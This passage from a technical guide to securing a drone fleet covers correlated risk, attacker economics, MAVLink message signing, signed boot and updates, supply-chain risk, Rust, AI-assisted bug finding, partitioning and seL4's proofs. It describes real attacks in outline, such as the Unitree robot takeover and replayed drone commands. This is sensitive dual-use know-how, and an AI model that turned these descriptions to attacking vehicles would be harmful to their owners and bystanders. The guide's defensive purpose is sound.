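If the attacks are unrelated, the yearly losses stay close to that average. The owner loses no drones in about 37% of years, one drone in another 37%, and more than five in less than 0.1% of years. If all the risk comes from a single shared flaw, the owner loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and the whole fleet in the remaining year. A few spare drones would cover the scattered losses, but losing the whole fleet at once would probably end the business.

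A record without losses is also much less reassuring when the flaw is shared. If attacks are unrelated, the chance of ten years without a loss is about 1 in 22,000, so an owner with that record could conclude that the drones were safer than expected. With a shared flaw, ten years without a loss is 99% likely, even though the risk is just as high.

The owner could run different software on half of the drones. If each version has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of being attacked through a fatal flaw, the average loss is still one drone a year. The chance of losing the whole fleet in the same year falls to 1 in a million if the flaws are independent, though Knight and Leveson's results suggest that it would fall by less. The owner would have to maintain two sets of software, and a thief who wants pictures from any drone could attack whichever version is weaker.

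### Attackers who choose and learn

Real attackers look for the weakest path and try again when they fail, but these calculations treat attacks as random. If a barrier stops nine attempts in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of getting through. Many of those attempts may go unnoticed, because the attacker can practise on a drone bought for the purpose. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who find a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it.

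Attackers also save effort by beating layers one at a time. Suppose they have a one-in-ten chance of passing each of two barriers. If they must pass both in a single attempt, they need 100 attempts on average. If they can tell when they have passed the first barrier and can stay behind it, they need about ten attempts for each, or 20 in total. Reloading the mission computer's software every night helps because it can send an intruder back to the start.

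The effort that a layer adds can be a better measure of its worth than the share of attacks it stops. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculated this effort for a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and follows the majority, so an attacker has to control two channels to feed it false readings. In their model, the attacker has found a way to narrow down the possible keys and tries the remaining ones at random.

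If all the channels use the same key, an attacker who tries a fifth of the possible keys has a 20% chance of success. If each channel has its own key, the same chance takes more than three times the effort, even if the attacker uses the most efficient method, which is to work on one channel at a time. Compared with a shared key, separate keys make a 2% chance of success take about ten times the effort, but certain success only twice the effort. Separate keys therefore help most when the encryption is already hard to break, and little when it is weak.

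Criminals also compare the effort with what they can earn. In the drone's attack tree, the Wi-Fi route costs $60,000. The attacker spends $58,000 of this on breaking into the mission computer and working out the command format, and pays it only once because all the drones run the same software. The other $2,000 is for waiting near a hangar, and the attacker pays it again for each drone. Suppose a gang can extort $5,000 for every drone it disables. It loses $55,000 if it attacks only one drone, starts to profit with the 20th and makes $242,000 from 100.

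Doubling the one-off cost to $116,000 only delays the first profit until the 39th drone. A better defence is to add $4,000 to the cost of attacking each drone, perhaps by giving every drone its own secret key. Each attack then costs $6,000 and brings in $5,000, so the gang can never make a profit.

That advantage disappears if AI cuts the cost of software work to a tenth. The one-off cost falls to $5,800 and the extra work on each drone to $400, so the gang starts making a profit with the third drone. The owner therefore needs to add work that AI can't make cheap. For example, the drone could install new software only after someone presses a button on its body. None of this would deter an attacker who wants to hurt a particular person regardless of profit, but it would still take more of that attacker's time and money.

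### When an extra layer makes things worse

Every new layer adds hardware or software that can fail, and Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can even make a system less reliable for this reason. Suppose a new safety check halves the drone's 1% yearly risk of hitting someone, but has a 0.7% chance each year of causing such an accident through its own faults. The total yearly risk then rises to 1.2%.

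Something similar happened on 19 July 2024, with no attacker involved, to customers of CrowdStrike, whose software monitors computers for signs of attack. That morning CrowdStrike released an update to collect information on possible new attack techniques, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). More than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

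CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that made the software try to read the 21st item on a list of 20. Because the software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, reading past the end of the list crashed the whole computer. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software was running again.

CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, but they all missed the same fault. All 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st item, so none revealed that it was missing. The first updates sent to customers also accepted any value. A separate program checked each update before release, but it was written as if all 21 items would be there.

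The outage is a good reason to avoid layers that can crash the whole machine, and to avoid changing every machine at once. It is a weaker argument against layers in general, because one more check would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike has since made the software check the length of the list before reading from it. It also now releases such updates in stages, starting with a small group and reversing the change if problems appear. If the drone's owner updated ten drones first, a similar fault would ground ten instead of 1,000, but the other 990 would have to wait for an urgent security fix.

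A protective layer can also give attackers a new way in. Attackers have repeatedly broken into companies through flaws in their firewalls and remote-access gateways. These devices are attractive targets because they can be reached from the internet and often have wide access to the network behind them.

Gashi and colleagues calculate a related trade-off for their three channels. Suppose five manufacturers sell the encryption parts, and one manufacturer's parts have a serious flaw that only the attacker knows about. If the designer picks one manufacturer at random for all three channels, the attacker has a 20% chance of being able to both read and falsify the messages. If the designer uses three manufacturers, the attacker cannot falsify the result, because that takes two flawed channels, but the chance that the attacker can read the messages rises to 60%. Using three manufacturers is worthwhile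 if falsified messages would do more than twice as much damage as leaked ones. That is very likely true of commands to a drone's motors, but probably not of confidential pictures.

Before adding any layer, the owner should ask what an intruder would gain by taking it over. An intruder who controlled a filter that can only discard messages could do serious harm by blocking commands, but one who controlled a monitoring program with full access to both computers would control the whole drone.

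Extra layers can also make people careless. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: one error can defeat all the guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system based on these ideas, and the results supported two of the three. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens at real sites, but the same temptations exist in engineering. The team responsible for the drone's Wi-Fi may put off fixing the login because the flight computer has a filter. If the owner responds to a new safety check by flying over crowds twice as often, the extra flights could cancel its benefit.

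The owner can reduce this danger by giving a layer no credit until someone has tested it with the other layers switched off. In *Cyber Resiliency Approaches and Controls to Mitigate Adversary Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures*, Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2021) matched NIST's techniques to known methods of attack for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. They describe the expected effects as "testable hypotheses" and acknowledge that their matching is partly subjective. An owner who has to decide before testing is safer assuming that a new barrier will do less than its maker claims. For example, the stronger Wi-Fi login would still pay for itself if it cut the chance of entry by only a quarter, saving $10,000 a year for $8,000.

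## Making the first break-in harder

The stronger Wi-Fi login protects only one of the example drone's entrances. An engineer would usually first remove the entrances nobody uses, then restrict who can use the rest, and finally look for flaws in the software behind them. This order saves effort because nobody has to search for bugs in a program the drone no longer runs.

### Removing unneeded services and ports

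A service is a program that waits for other computers to connect to it, and a port is the numbered address where it waits. Drones may ship with services that only the developers needed, such as remote login or file sharing. Each one adds to the attack surface even if nobody uses it.

ArduPilot is a free program that flies many kinds of drone. ArduPilot's *Security* lists the ways into a flight computer, including the radio, the USB port, the memory card and the internal network, all of which the software trusts by default. The project advises owners to disable any they don't need. Owners can also build a version with only the features and drivers their drone needs, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit.

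The engineer scans the example drone from outside for open ports and compares the result with the services that inspections and maintenance need. Suppose the scan finds nine services and the drone needs three. The engineer deletes the other six instead of switching them off, so that a technician can't switch them back on by accident. The maintenance Wi-Fi has to stay, but it can remain off until someone presses a button on the drone, and then run for 15 minutes.

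This takes a few days' work and makes some jobs less convenient, since nobody can log in remotely to rescue a drone stuck on a riverbank. The measure usually fails because an update reinstalls a service, or because a technician enables one for a repair and forgets to disable it again. The drone still flies normally, so the owner will notice only by repeating the scan after every update and repair.

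### Authenticating commands

The radio link has to stay open during flight. Many drones use MAVLink, a standard format for messages between drones and ground stations, and a basic MAVLink message contains no proof of who sent it. A stranger in range of an unsecured link can change flight settings, load a new mission, open a command line on the flight computer or make the drone crash, according to *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, a guide for PX4, another free flight program.

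PX4's developers leave the link open for development and testing, and expect whoever builds the finished drone to secure it. A builder can easily miss this. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US catalogue of software flaws, lists the open default with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

The solution within MAVLink is to sign each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* gives the procedure:

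1. The owner stores the same 32-byte secret key in the ground station and the drone.
2. The sender adds a timestamp to each message. It counts in steps of 10 microseconds from the start of 2015 and must increase with every message.
3. The sender joins the key, the message and the timestamp and calculates their hash, a fixed-length number that changes completely if any part of the input changes. The first 48 bits of the hash are the signature.
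4. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and discards the message if the result differs.
5. The receiver also discards a message whose timestamp is earlier than the last one from the same sender on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

An attacker without the key could try to guess a signature, but there are about 281 trillion possibilities. At 1,000 guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 4,500 years on average. But if the owner made the key from a short password, the attacker can record one signed message and test likely passwords against it in private.

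The timestamp is meant to prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine command and sends it again later. Yesterday's order to land still has a valid signature, but its timestamp is too old. This works only if the drone's clock is roughly right. PX4 saves the latest timestamp when it shuts down properly, but PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that most people just pull out the battery. The saved timestamp is then usually from the day the owner installed the key. Until the drone gets the correct time from satellites, it could accept a command that someone recorded last week. The *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends saving timestamps so that they survive a restart.

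Signing adds only 13 bytes to a message, but every device that sends commands has to support it. An older accessory may stop working when the owner turns signing on, which is easy to notice. A successful replay is harder to spot because the drone carries out an apparently normal command. The owner can find it by checking the drone's records for commands that the ground station never sent.

Anyone in range can still read signed messages, and PX4 accepts a few types of message without a signature, including the "heartbeat" that announces a device's presence. An encrypted radio link can protect both kinds of message. Neither signing nor encryption helps if an intruder controls the ground station, which holds the key. A ground station can switch off a drone's motors in mid-air "as a matter of course", according to ArduPilot.

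### Giving every drone its own keys

In September 2025, two researchers showed how built-in encryption keys can help attackers take over robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes their attack on several models of Unitree robot dog and humanoid robot. Unitree had built the keys into the robots' software, so anyone who learned them could pass as an authorised user over Bluetooth. The robots would also run commands hidden in their Wi-Fi settings, and those commands had full control of the machine. An infected robot could attack others in Bluetooth range without human help.

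The researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had contacted Unitree in May and published their findings after it stopped replying. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

The example drone could have a similar problem. PX4 keeps the MAVLink key in a file on the memory card, where anyone who has the card can read it, so a key shared by all 1,000 drones would be easy to steal. If each drone has its own key, a thief who finds a crashed drone learns only the key to that drone.

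The devices on a single drone can also share a key. In PX4's system, a camera that holds the key can send commands that appear to come from the ground station, because the signature shows only that the sender has the key. The engineer should therefore not give the camera the key.

The engineer can use digital signatures for jobs from the fleet server. The server signs each job with a private key, and the drones hold a public key that can check signatures but can't create them. A stolen drone then contains nothing that would help a thief forge a job.

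The main drawback of separate keys is that they take more work to manage. PX4 can't replace keys automatically, so at ten minutes a drone, one technician would need about 167 hours, or roughly a month, to replace all 1,000. The owner also has to protect the list of keys, perhaps in a hardware security module, a device that calculates signatures without releasing the keys inside it.

A common mistake is to leave a drone with no key or the default one. Until a PX4 drone has its first key, anyone who can reach the link can install one, so the owner should install the key over a cable before the first flight. If a stranger installs a key first, the owner will soon know, because the drone will reject the owner's commands. Two drones that share a key by accident show no symptoms, but the engineer can check for this by sending one drone a command signed with another drone's key.

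### Verifying software when the drone starts

All these checks run in software, so an attacker who replaces the software can remove them, as Miller and Valasek did with the Jeep's unsigned gateway firmware. A signed boot chain is designed to prevent this. The maker calculates a hash of each program and signs it with a private key. The drone then checks the programs one at a time as it starts:

1. The processor runs a small program that the manufacturer stored permanently in the chip, along with the maker's public key or a hash of that key.
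2. This program loads the bootloader, a larger program that prepares the drone to run its main software. It calculates the bootloader's hash and uses the public key to check the signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs. If not, the processor stops or loads a recovery program.
4. The bootloader checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system then checks the flight program.

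Some devices have more stages. For example, a device running Apertis, a version of Linux, may load separate secure firmware before the bootloader that starts Linux. Every stage has to check the next, because an attacker who can replace one unchecked program can make it skip all the later checks.

The chain confirms that the software was genuine when the drone started. An intruder can still exploit a bug in that software later, although restarting the drone removes malicious code that exists only in its working memory.

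Setting this up takes engineering time, and makers sometimes leave a test key in place. PX4 publishes its default test key with its source code, so anyone building a real drone must replace it. Otherwise, a stranger could sign software that the drone would accept, and nothing would look wrong. The engineer should try to install a program signed with the test key and confirm that the drone refuses it.

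A flight computer that correctly rejects software without a valid signature can look broken. In the ArduPilot forum discussion *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware*, a user had locked a flight computer to signed software and then loaded the ordinary version of ArduPilot. The computer kept restarting and never finished starting up, and the user was told this was normal. PX4 instead displays an error message when the signature check fails. Without a clear message, technicians may replace working parts or turn the check off.

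### Signed updates and rollback protection

The same method can protect new software on its way to the drone. An update from version 7 to version 8 would go like this:

1. The maker builds and tests version 8, then signs the file together with its version number and the drone model it is for.
2. The fleet server distributes the file. The private key isn't on the server, so an intruder there can't alter the file without making the signature invalid.
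3. The drone saves the file in a spare storage area and keeps version 7.
4. The drone checks the signature, the model and the version number.
5. Once it is on the ground with its motors off, the drone restarts with version 8, and the boot chain checks the software again.
6. If version 8 passes a self-test, the drone records 8 as the lowest version it will accept. If the test fails, the drone returns to version 7.

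Rollback protection means recording the lowest version the system will accept. Without this record, an attacker could reinstall version 7, which has a genuine signature, and exploit a flaw that version 8 fixed. The record has to be in storage that lets the number go up but never down.

This protection can fail while updates keep working. An advisory on Ecosyste.ms, which collects information about open-source software, describes a flaw in an update library called go-tuf. The library compared some new version numbers with zero instead of the last version it had accepted, so those checks always passed. The engineer can find this kind of mistake by testing whether the drone accepts an old version.

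Rollback protection also removes an easy way to undo a bad update. If version 8 malfunctions in cold weather, the owner can't reinstall version 7. The maker has to reissue the old code as version 9, with the security fix added.

An attacker who controls the server or the network can also hold back an update. Uptane, a standard for updating vehicle software, deals with this and other problems by dividing signing among four roles. The root role determines which keys are valid. The targets role signs descriptions of the software files, the snapshot role signs a list of what was released together, and the timestamp role signs short-lived notices about whether anything is new. A vehicle that stops receiving fresh notices can warn its owner. The maker rarely needs the root key, so it can keep the key in a safe.

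### Stolen signing keys and compromised suppliers

If the maker has only one signing key and a thief gets it, the drones will accept the thief's software as genuine, both in updates and at start-up. Rollback protection can make recovery harder, because the thief could release a "version 1,000" and the drones would then reject the maker's version 9.

To recover from a stolen key, the maker needs another key that the drones already accept. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* normally allows owners two key pairs of their own, so they could keep one offline as a spare. If the drones accept only the stolen key, technicians may have to replace chips by hand. Uptane's separate roles reduce the danger because a thief with one key may not be able to release software. They also slow urgent fixes because more people have to take part.

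The first sign of a theft may be a signed file that the maker never released. The owner can look for such files by comparing the hash of each drone's software with the hashes the maker has published, though malicious software could report a false hash.

A compromised supplier can cause similar harm without anyone stealing a key. For example, SolarWinds' customers in government and business installed a compromised update from a company they trusted. A maker can build each release on two separately managed machines and compare the resulting files. This comparison should reveal tampering with the tools on one machine, but not malicious code in a library that both machines use.

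Hardware suppliers are also difficult to check. Flack's opinion article *Blind spot* discusses cameras intended for the Royal Navy's K3 Scout uncrewed boats. Routine tests reportedly found that the cameras were sending regular signals to an address in China. Nobody had approved the cameras' internet connection, which they no longer have. The Ministry of Defence found no evidence that anyone had gained access to its data or systems.

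Buyers often know their direct suppliers well but know much less about those suppliers' own suppliers. Flack points out that changing to a trusted part can mean higher prices, longer waits, a redesign and more certification, and suggests scrutinising each part according to what it can do. On the example drone, the programmable camera therefore deserves more attention than the propellers. The Royal Navy case also suggests testing a new camera by running it on an isolated network and recording every address it contacts.

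### Checking incoming data

Genuine software still has to handle data from outside. A parser is the part of a program that turns incoming data into values the rest of the program can use. A strict parser for the drone's jobs would accept a message only if it has the right length, contains a known command and gives a height between 0 and 120 metres. It would discard anything else without trying to repair it.

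How a programmer writes such a rule can affect what it lets through. Computers have a value called "not a number", which results from calculations such as zero divided by zero. This value is neither below 0 nor above 120, so it passes a rule that rejects only heights that are below 0 or above 120, but not one that accepts only heights from 0 to 120.

About 80% of the vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue relate to parsing, according to *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The percentage depends on how broadly one defines parsing, and DARPA uses it to promote tools it funded. Still, both the Unitree attack and the CrowdStrike outage involved software that failed to check incoming data properly.

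DARPA's Safe Documents programme tried to make parsers more reliable. The rules for many file formats are ambiguous, so two programs can interpret the same file differently. For example, a security check may interpret a file as a harmless picture, but the same file may make the picture-analysis program misbehave. Its researchers wrote down the rules that real files follow, removed ambiguities and built tools to create verified parsers for common document formats.

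A verified parser comes with a formal proof of how it behaves. Researchers have proved far more about seL4, a small operating-system core, but verifying a parser is more manageable for most companies. Even so, DARPA acknowledges that some of the work needs specialists, that ordinary programmers need training, and that the tools are less polished than normal ones.

A proof of correctness shows only that software meets its specification, so DARPA goes too far when it suggests that such a proof "implies someone cannot hack it". If the specification allows an order to fly into a bridge, a verified parser will accept that order, and the problem will be visible only in how the drone moves. A specification that is too strict is easier to find, because genuine jobs will fail to load and the number of discarded messages will rise.

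### Removing memory-safety bugs

Some of the most dangerous bugs let an attacker change the computer's memory. Suppose the drone reserves 16 bytes for the name of a job, and the next four bytes hold its maximum height. An attacker sends a message with a 20-byte name. A program written in C or C++ may copy all 20 bytes unless the programmer added a length check. The last four bytes then replace the maximum height with a number the attacker chose.

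This is a buffer overflow, one type of memory-safety bug. With a longer name, an attacker may be able to make the computer run malicious code. In another type, called "use after free", the program gives up a piece of memory but keeps using it, even though it may now contain an attacker's data.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent both in ordinary code. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects code that could use memory after giving it up. Other checks happen while the program runs, so in the job-name example a Rust program would normally stop instead of writing past the 16 bytes. That protects the maximum height, but a flight program that stops in mid-air is also dangerous, so the programmer still has to make the program reject the message and keep running. Rust would not have given MAVLink authentication or stopped the Unitree robots from running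 commands in their Wi-Fi settings.

Google has published some of the best evidence on how much Rust helps, though it comes from phones. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025, memory-safety bugs made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 about five years later (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share didn't shrink only because other bugs became more common.

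Google estimates that its C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, while its Rust code has had 0.2. The Rust estimate comes from a single bug in about 5 million lines, which Google fixed before release. With so little data, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1 per million lines, but that would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The difference in the code's age casts more doubt on the comparison, because people have had many more years to find bugs in the older code.

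About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in "unsafe" sections, where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. If those sections had as many bugs per line as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200, but Google has found one. Drone software controls a lot of hardware, so it might need a larger share of unsafe code.

The one bug was a buffer overflow in a library that reads pictures. Android's standard memory manager would have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because it places forbidden areas next to some blocks of memory, and any attempt to write there crashes the program. These crashes also helped Google find the bug, but the crash reports did not clearly show an overflow, which slowed the response.

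Using Rust also saved Google's programmers time. They spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and had to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. A small drone company might not save as much at first, because its programmers would have to learn Rust.

Rewriting old code takes more work. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that a phone's modem contains tens of megabytes of mostly secret code, and that replacing it all is unrealistic in the near term. Google replaced only the modem's parser for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. This added about 371 kilobytes, which may be too much for the smallest controllers. The example drone's engineer could similarly start with the programs that read radio and Wi-Fi messages and leave the motor calculations in C++.

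### Using AI to find bugs first

Much of the existing C and C++ code will remain in use for years, so defenders need to find its bugs before attackers do. One established method is fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed or random inputs and records any that crash it. ArduPilot treats any crash caused by malformed data as a bug.

AI agents can now do more of this work. An agent can read the code, create an input meant to cause a failure, and run the program with it. If the program fails, the agent can write a fix and repeat the tests. At the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The workflow that Bajaj and colleagues described in 2026 could also help defenders search a drone's firmware for flaws.

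Defenders have the advantage of searching for flaws before they release the software, with full access to the source code. But attackers can use the same tools, and they need only one flaw that the defenders missed. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the software is safe, and contestants at events such as Pwn2Own Automotive still find flaws in commercial products.

Checking the results also takes time. Most security reports ArduPilot receives come from fuzzing, and many describe attacks that work only if the attacker already controls the ground station. AI could produce such reports faster than a small team can read them, so the team may want a working demonstration with each one. An AI-written fix may also stop one input from crashing the program without removing the underlying flaw. Programmers can check for this by trying variations of the original input.

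### Fixing bugs without repeating every safety test

Finding more bugs means releasing more updates, and frequent updates conflict with safety testing. Safety approval for a drone or car normally applies to the software version the assessors examined. After each change, engineers have to work out what it could affect and repeat the relevant tests. If that took four weeks and cost $30,000, an owner who installed a fix every month would spend $360,000 a year on tests. The drones would also fly with a known flaw for most of the year.

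Waiting to install a fix is risky because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the fix changed. If the flaw is in an open-source library, they may see the fix before the drone's maker has started testing it. But installing fixes without testing them could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's. Vander Stoep describes a 90-day patch window as the industry standard even for phones, which need no flight tests. Flack notes that a military machine may stay in service for 20 or 30 years, so it could need many fixes.

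The engineer can reduce the conflict by agreeing with the assessors in advance on which tests each kind of change requires. A fix to the Wi-Fi program shouldn't need a full set of flight tests if the designers can show that the program cannot affect the flight computer. The assessors can also approve some temporary measures in advance. For example, if someone finds a flaw in the Wi-Fi program, the owner could switch off the Wi-Fi on all 1,000 drones the same day, and technicians could read the flight records by cable until the fix was ready.

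The owner can't do this for a flaw in the program that reads radio messages, because the drones need the radio to fly. The remaining choices are to fly for four weeks with the flaw, install a fix that nobody has fully tested, or ground the fleet.

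## Dividing the machine so that a break-in stays in one part

Flying for four weeks with a known flaw in the radio program is less dangerous if an intruder who exploits it can't reach the motors. Designers try to contain intruders by dividing the machine into partitions and controlling what passes between them. The example drone's first design has no such control, so an intruder who breaks into the camera can fly the drone.

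### Partitions, least privilege and capabilities

Under least privilege, an engineer gives each program only the access it needs for its task. The drone's picture-analysis program gets the camera's pictures and a way to report cracks, but not the radio key, the Wi-Fi settings or a connection to the flight computer. This limits the damage from a break-in even if the engineer doesn't know which program contains a flaw.

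Most operating systems enforce such rules with access-control lists. Each file or device has a list of the users who may access it, and a program has all the permissions of the user who runs it. These checks can fail when one program does a job for another. Suppose the drone's logging program may write to any file and the Wi-Fi program may write to none. An intruder in the Wi-Fi program asks the logger to save a record under the name of the file that holds the drone's height limit. The operating system checks only the logger's permissions, so the logger overwrites the limit. Security engineers call this a confused-deputy attack.

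Capabilities can prevent a confused-deputy attack. A capability is a reference to one object, such as a file or a message channel, together with the right to use it in certain ways. The kernel stores capabilities where programs can't forge them, and a program without a capability for an object can't use that object at all. To have the logger write to a file, the Wi-Fi program would have to give it a capability for that file, and the Wi-Fi program has none for the height limit. According to Heiser's article *seL4* (2026), which is about a small kernel that uses capabilities, all mainstream operating systems use access-control lists instead and are open to confused-deputy attacks.

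### Ways to separate software, from weak to strong

| Method | What keeps the parts separate | Main cost | How an intruder crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | The operating system's kernel gives each program its own memory | Almost nothing | A flaw in the kernel; file permissions that are too generous |
| Containers | The same kernel also gives each group of programs its own view of files and networks | A little memory; more settings to get right | A flaw in the kernel; a setting that exposes the main system's files |
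| Virtual machines | A hypervisor, a program that lets several operating systems share one computer | Memory and processing time for each extra operating system | A flaw in the hypervisor or in the devices it imitates |
| Verified separation kernel | A small kernel with a mathematical proof of isolation | Specialist engineers; a limited choice of processors | Something the proof assumes or omits; harmful data on a permitted channel |
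| Separate computers | Separate processors and memory | Parts, weight, power and wiring in every machine | Harmful messages on the link between them |
| One-way link | Hardware that carries data in only one direction | No replies, so the sender can't tell what arrived | Harmful data in the permitted direction; people who carry files around the link |

Processes and containers all depend on one kernel, and the Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. OpenAI reported that its AI agents had found 948 distinct flaws in it that could give a program more power than it should have, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The search cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,300 a flaw. OpenAI also wrote patches for the flaws, and a drone would contain far fewer of them because it runs only a small part of the kernel's code. But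 an intruder who already controls one program on the drone needs only one unpatched flaw to gain more power over the machine.

Several such barriers can also fail together. Web browsers run each page's code in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions. According to Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux*, Anthropic says one of its unreleased models combined four flaws in Chrome to start a program outside the sandbox. Root.cz notes that Anthropic's account includes no independent replication of the test.

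A virtual machine runs its own copy of an operating system, so an intruder who takes over that copy still has to get past the hypervisor. Hypervisors can be much smaller than Linux, but they have flaws too, especially in the code that imitates disks and network cards.

Separate computers avoid a shared kernel. At an invented price of $60 each, adding a computer to each of the 1,000 drones would cost $60,000, and the extra weight would shorten every flight. Separation also achieves little if one computer carries out every command from the other, as the flight computer does in the drone's first design.

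A one-way link would suit the drone's flight records. The flight computer could send them to a recorder over a cable with a single data wire, and a technician could read the recorder over Wi-Fi. An intruder on the Wi-Fi would have no wire for sending commands to the flight computer. The same cable wouldn't work between the mission computer and the flight computer, because the planner has to send instructions and also receive the drone's position.

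### Gateways that filter a vehicle's messages

A car has too many controllers for each to have a private link, so carmakers put them on several CAN buses and join the buses with a gateway, a small computer that controls which messages pass between them.

A message in the basic CAN format has one of 2,048 identifiers and up to eight bytes of data. The gateway can't verify which device sent it, but does know which bus it came from. It could check each message like this:

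1. Look up whether this identifier may cross from this bus to the other.
2. Check that the data has the right length and that the values are within set limits.
3. Count how often the identifier has crossed in the last second, and stop it if it exceeds its limit.
4. Check that the message suits the state of the vehicle. For example, a request to test the brakes may cross only when the car is parked.

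The gateway discards any message that fails a check. For the last check, it should take the car's speed from the bus that connects the brakes and engine, since an intruder on the entertainment bus could falsely report that the car is parked.

The hardware is cheap, but someone has to maintain the rules. Each new feature that sends messages between buses needs a new rule, and if an engineer forgets to add it, the feature will seem broken. Engineers under pressure may then allow a range of identifiers to get the feature working.

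Attackers can get past a gateway by reprogramming it, as Miller and Valasek did in the Jeep, so the gateway needs a signature check on its own software. They can also send messages that the gateway's rules permit. For example, if the entertainment computer controls automatic parking, the gateway has to let its steering commands through. Moving the parking function to the other side of the gateway would be safer. The gateway also can't protect devices on the same bus from each other, such as the Jeep's steering and radio.

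### The seL4 kernel and its proofs

Gateways, hypervisors and kernels all contain software that might have flaws. seL4's developers have gone furthest in trying to rule such flaws out. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that contains only the functions that need full control of the processor. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code. Heiser, who works on seL4 at UNSW Sydney, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean 10 to 30 bugs in a kernel of that size and at least 40,000 in Linux. Testing can't show that no bugs remain, so the developers wrote a mathematical proof and had a computer check every step. The original proof took 11 person-years and needed 200,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code.

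Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explain the main properties that seL4's developers have proved:

- Functional correctness means that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. This rules out buffer overflows and crashes in the code that the proof covers.
- Authority confinement means that no program can gain more access than the access policy predicts. If the policy gives the picture-analysis program no access to the flight computer, no sequence of requests can change that.
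- Integrity means that a program can't change data without permission. If the picture-analysis program can only send messages to the planner, it can alter what the planner receives but can't overwrite the planned route.
- Confidentiality means that a program can't learn anything about another program without permission.

For some processors, the developers have also proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so they don't have to trust the compiler. The kernel also prevents one program from using up another's memory (a property called availability), because a program has to supply any memory the kernel needs to serve it.

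These properties concern only the kernel, so a program that runs on it can still fly the drone into a bridge.

### What the proofs assume and leave out

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold. On Arm processors, about 340 lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines that run when the kernel starts have to be correct. The hardware also has to work as its specification describes. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, an attack that accesses some memory locations so often that the contents of neighbouring ones change.

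Direct memory access is a more practical problem for the drone. A camera interface may write pictures into memory without involving the processor. If an intruder can make it overwrite the kernel, the kernel's proofs no longer apply. Many processors have a unit that confines each device to its own area of memory, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* shows that no current proof covers this unit. The drone's engineer would have to check the unit by other means or verify the camera's driver.

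The confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing channels. Two partitions may share a cache, a small fast memory inside the processor. An intruder in one partition may learn what the other has been doing by measuring how long its own memory requests take. This can't directly change a command to the motors, but it could reveal a secret key that lets the intruder forge commands. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on proving that there are no such leaks, which relies on a new agreement about how the hardware must behave. Sison adds that developers who read seL4's manual would expect slightly more than anyone has yet proved.

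The access policy can be wrong too. A system of the size Klein and colleagues describe has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistake could give the camera a path to the motors. Their tool, CAmkES, therefore generates the settings from a description of the components and their connections. It also produces a proof that the settings allow the same connections as the description. The proof doesn't catch errors in the description itself, such as a connection that an engineer shouldn't have included.

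The proofs apply only when seL4 runs on one processor core, though most modern processors have several. The available proofs also differ by processor type. The table combines the configurations page with the seL4 Foundation's more recent *seL4 News*, which reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was finished in 2026.

| Processor | Proofs include support for virtual machines | Main properties proved |
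|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, standard version | No | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality, match with compiled program |
| 32-bit Arm, virtual-machine version | Yes | Correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86, common in PCs | No | Correctness |

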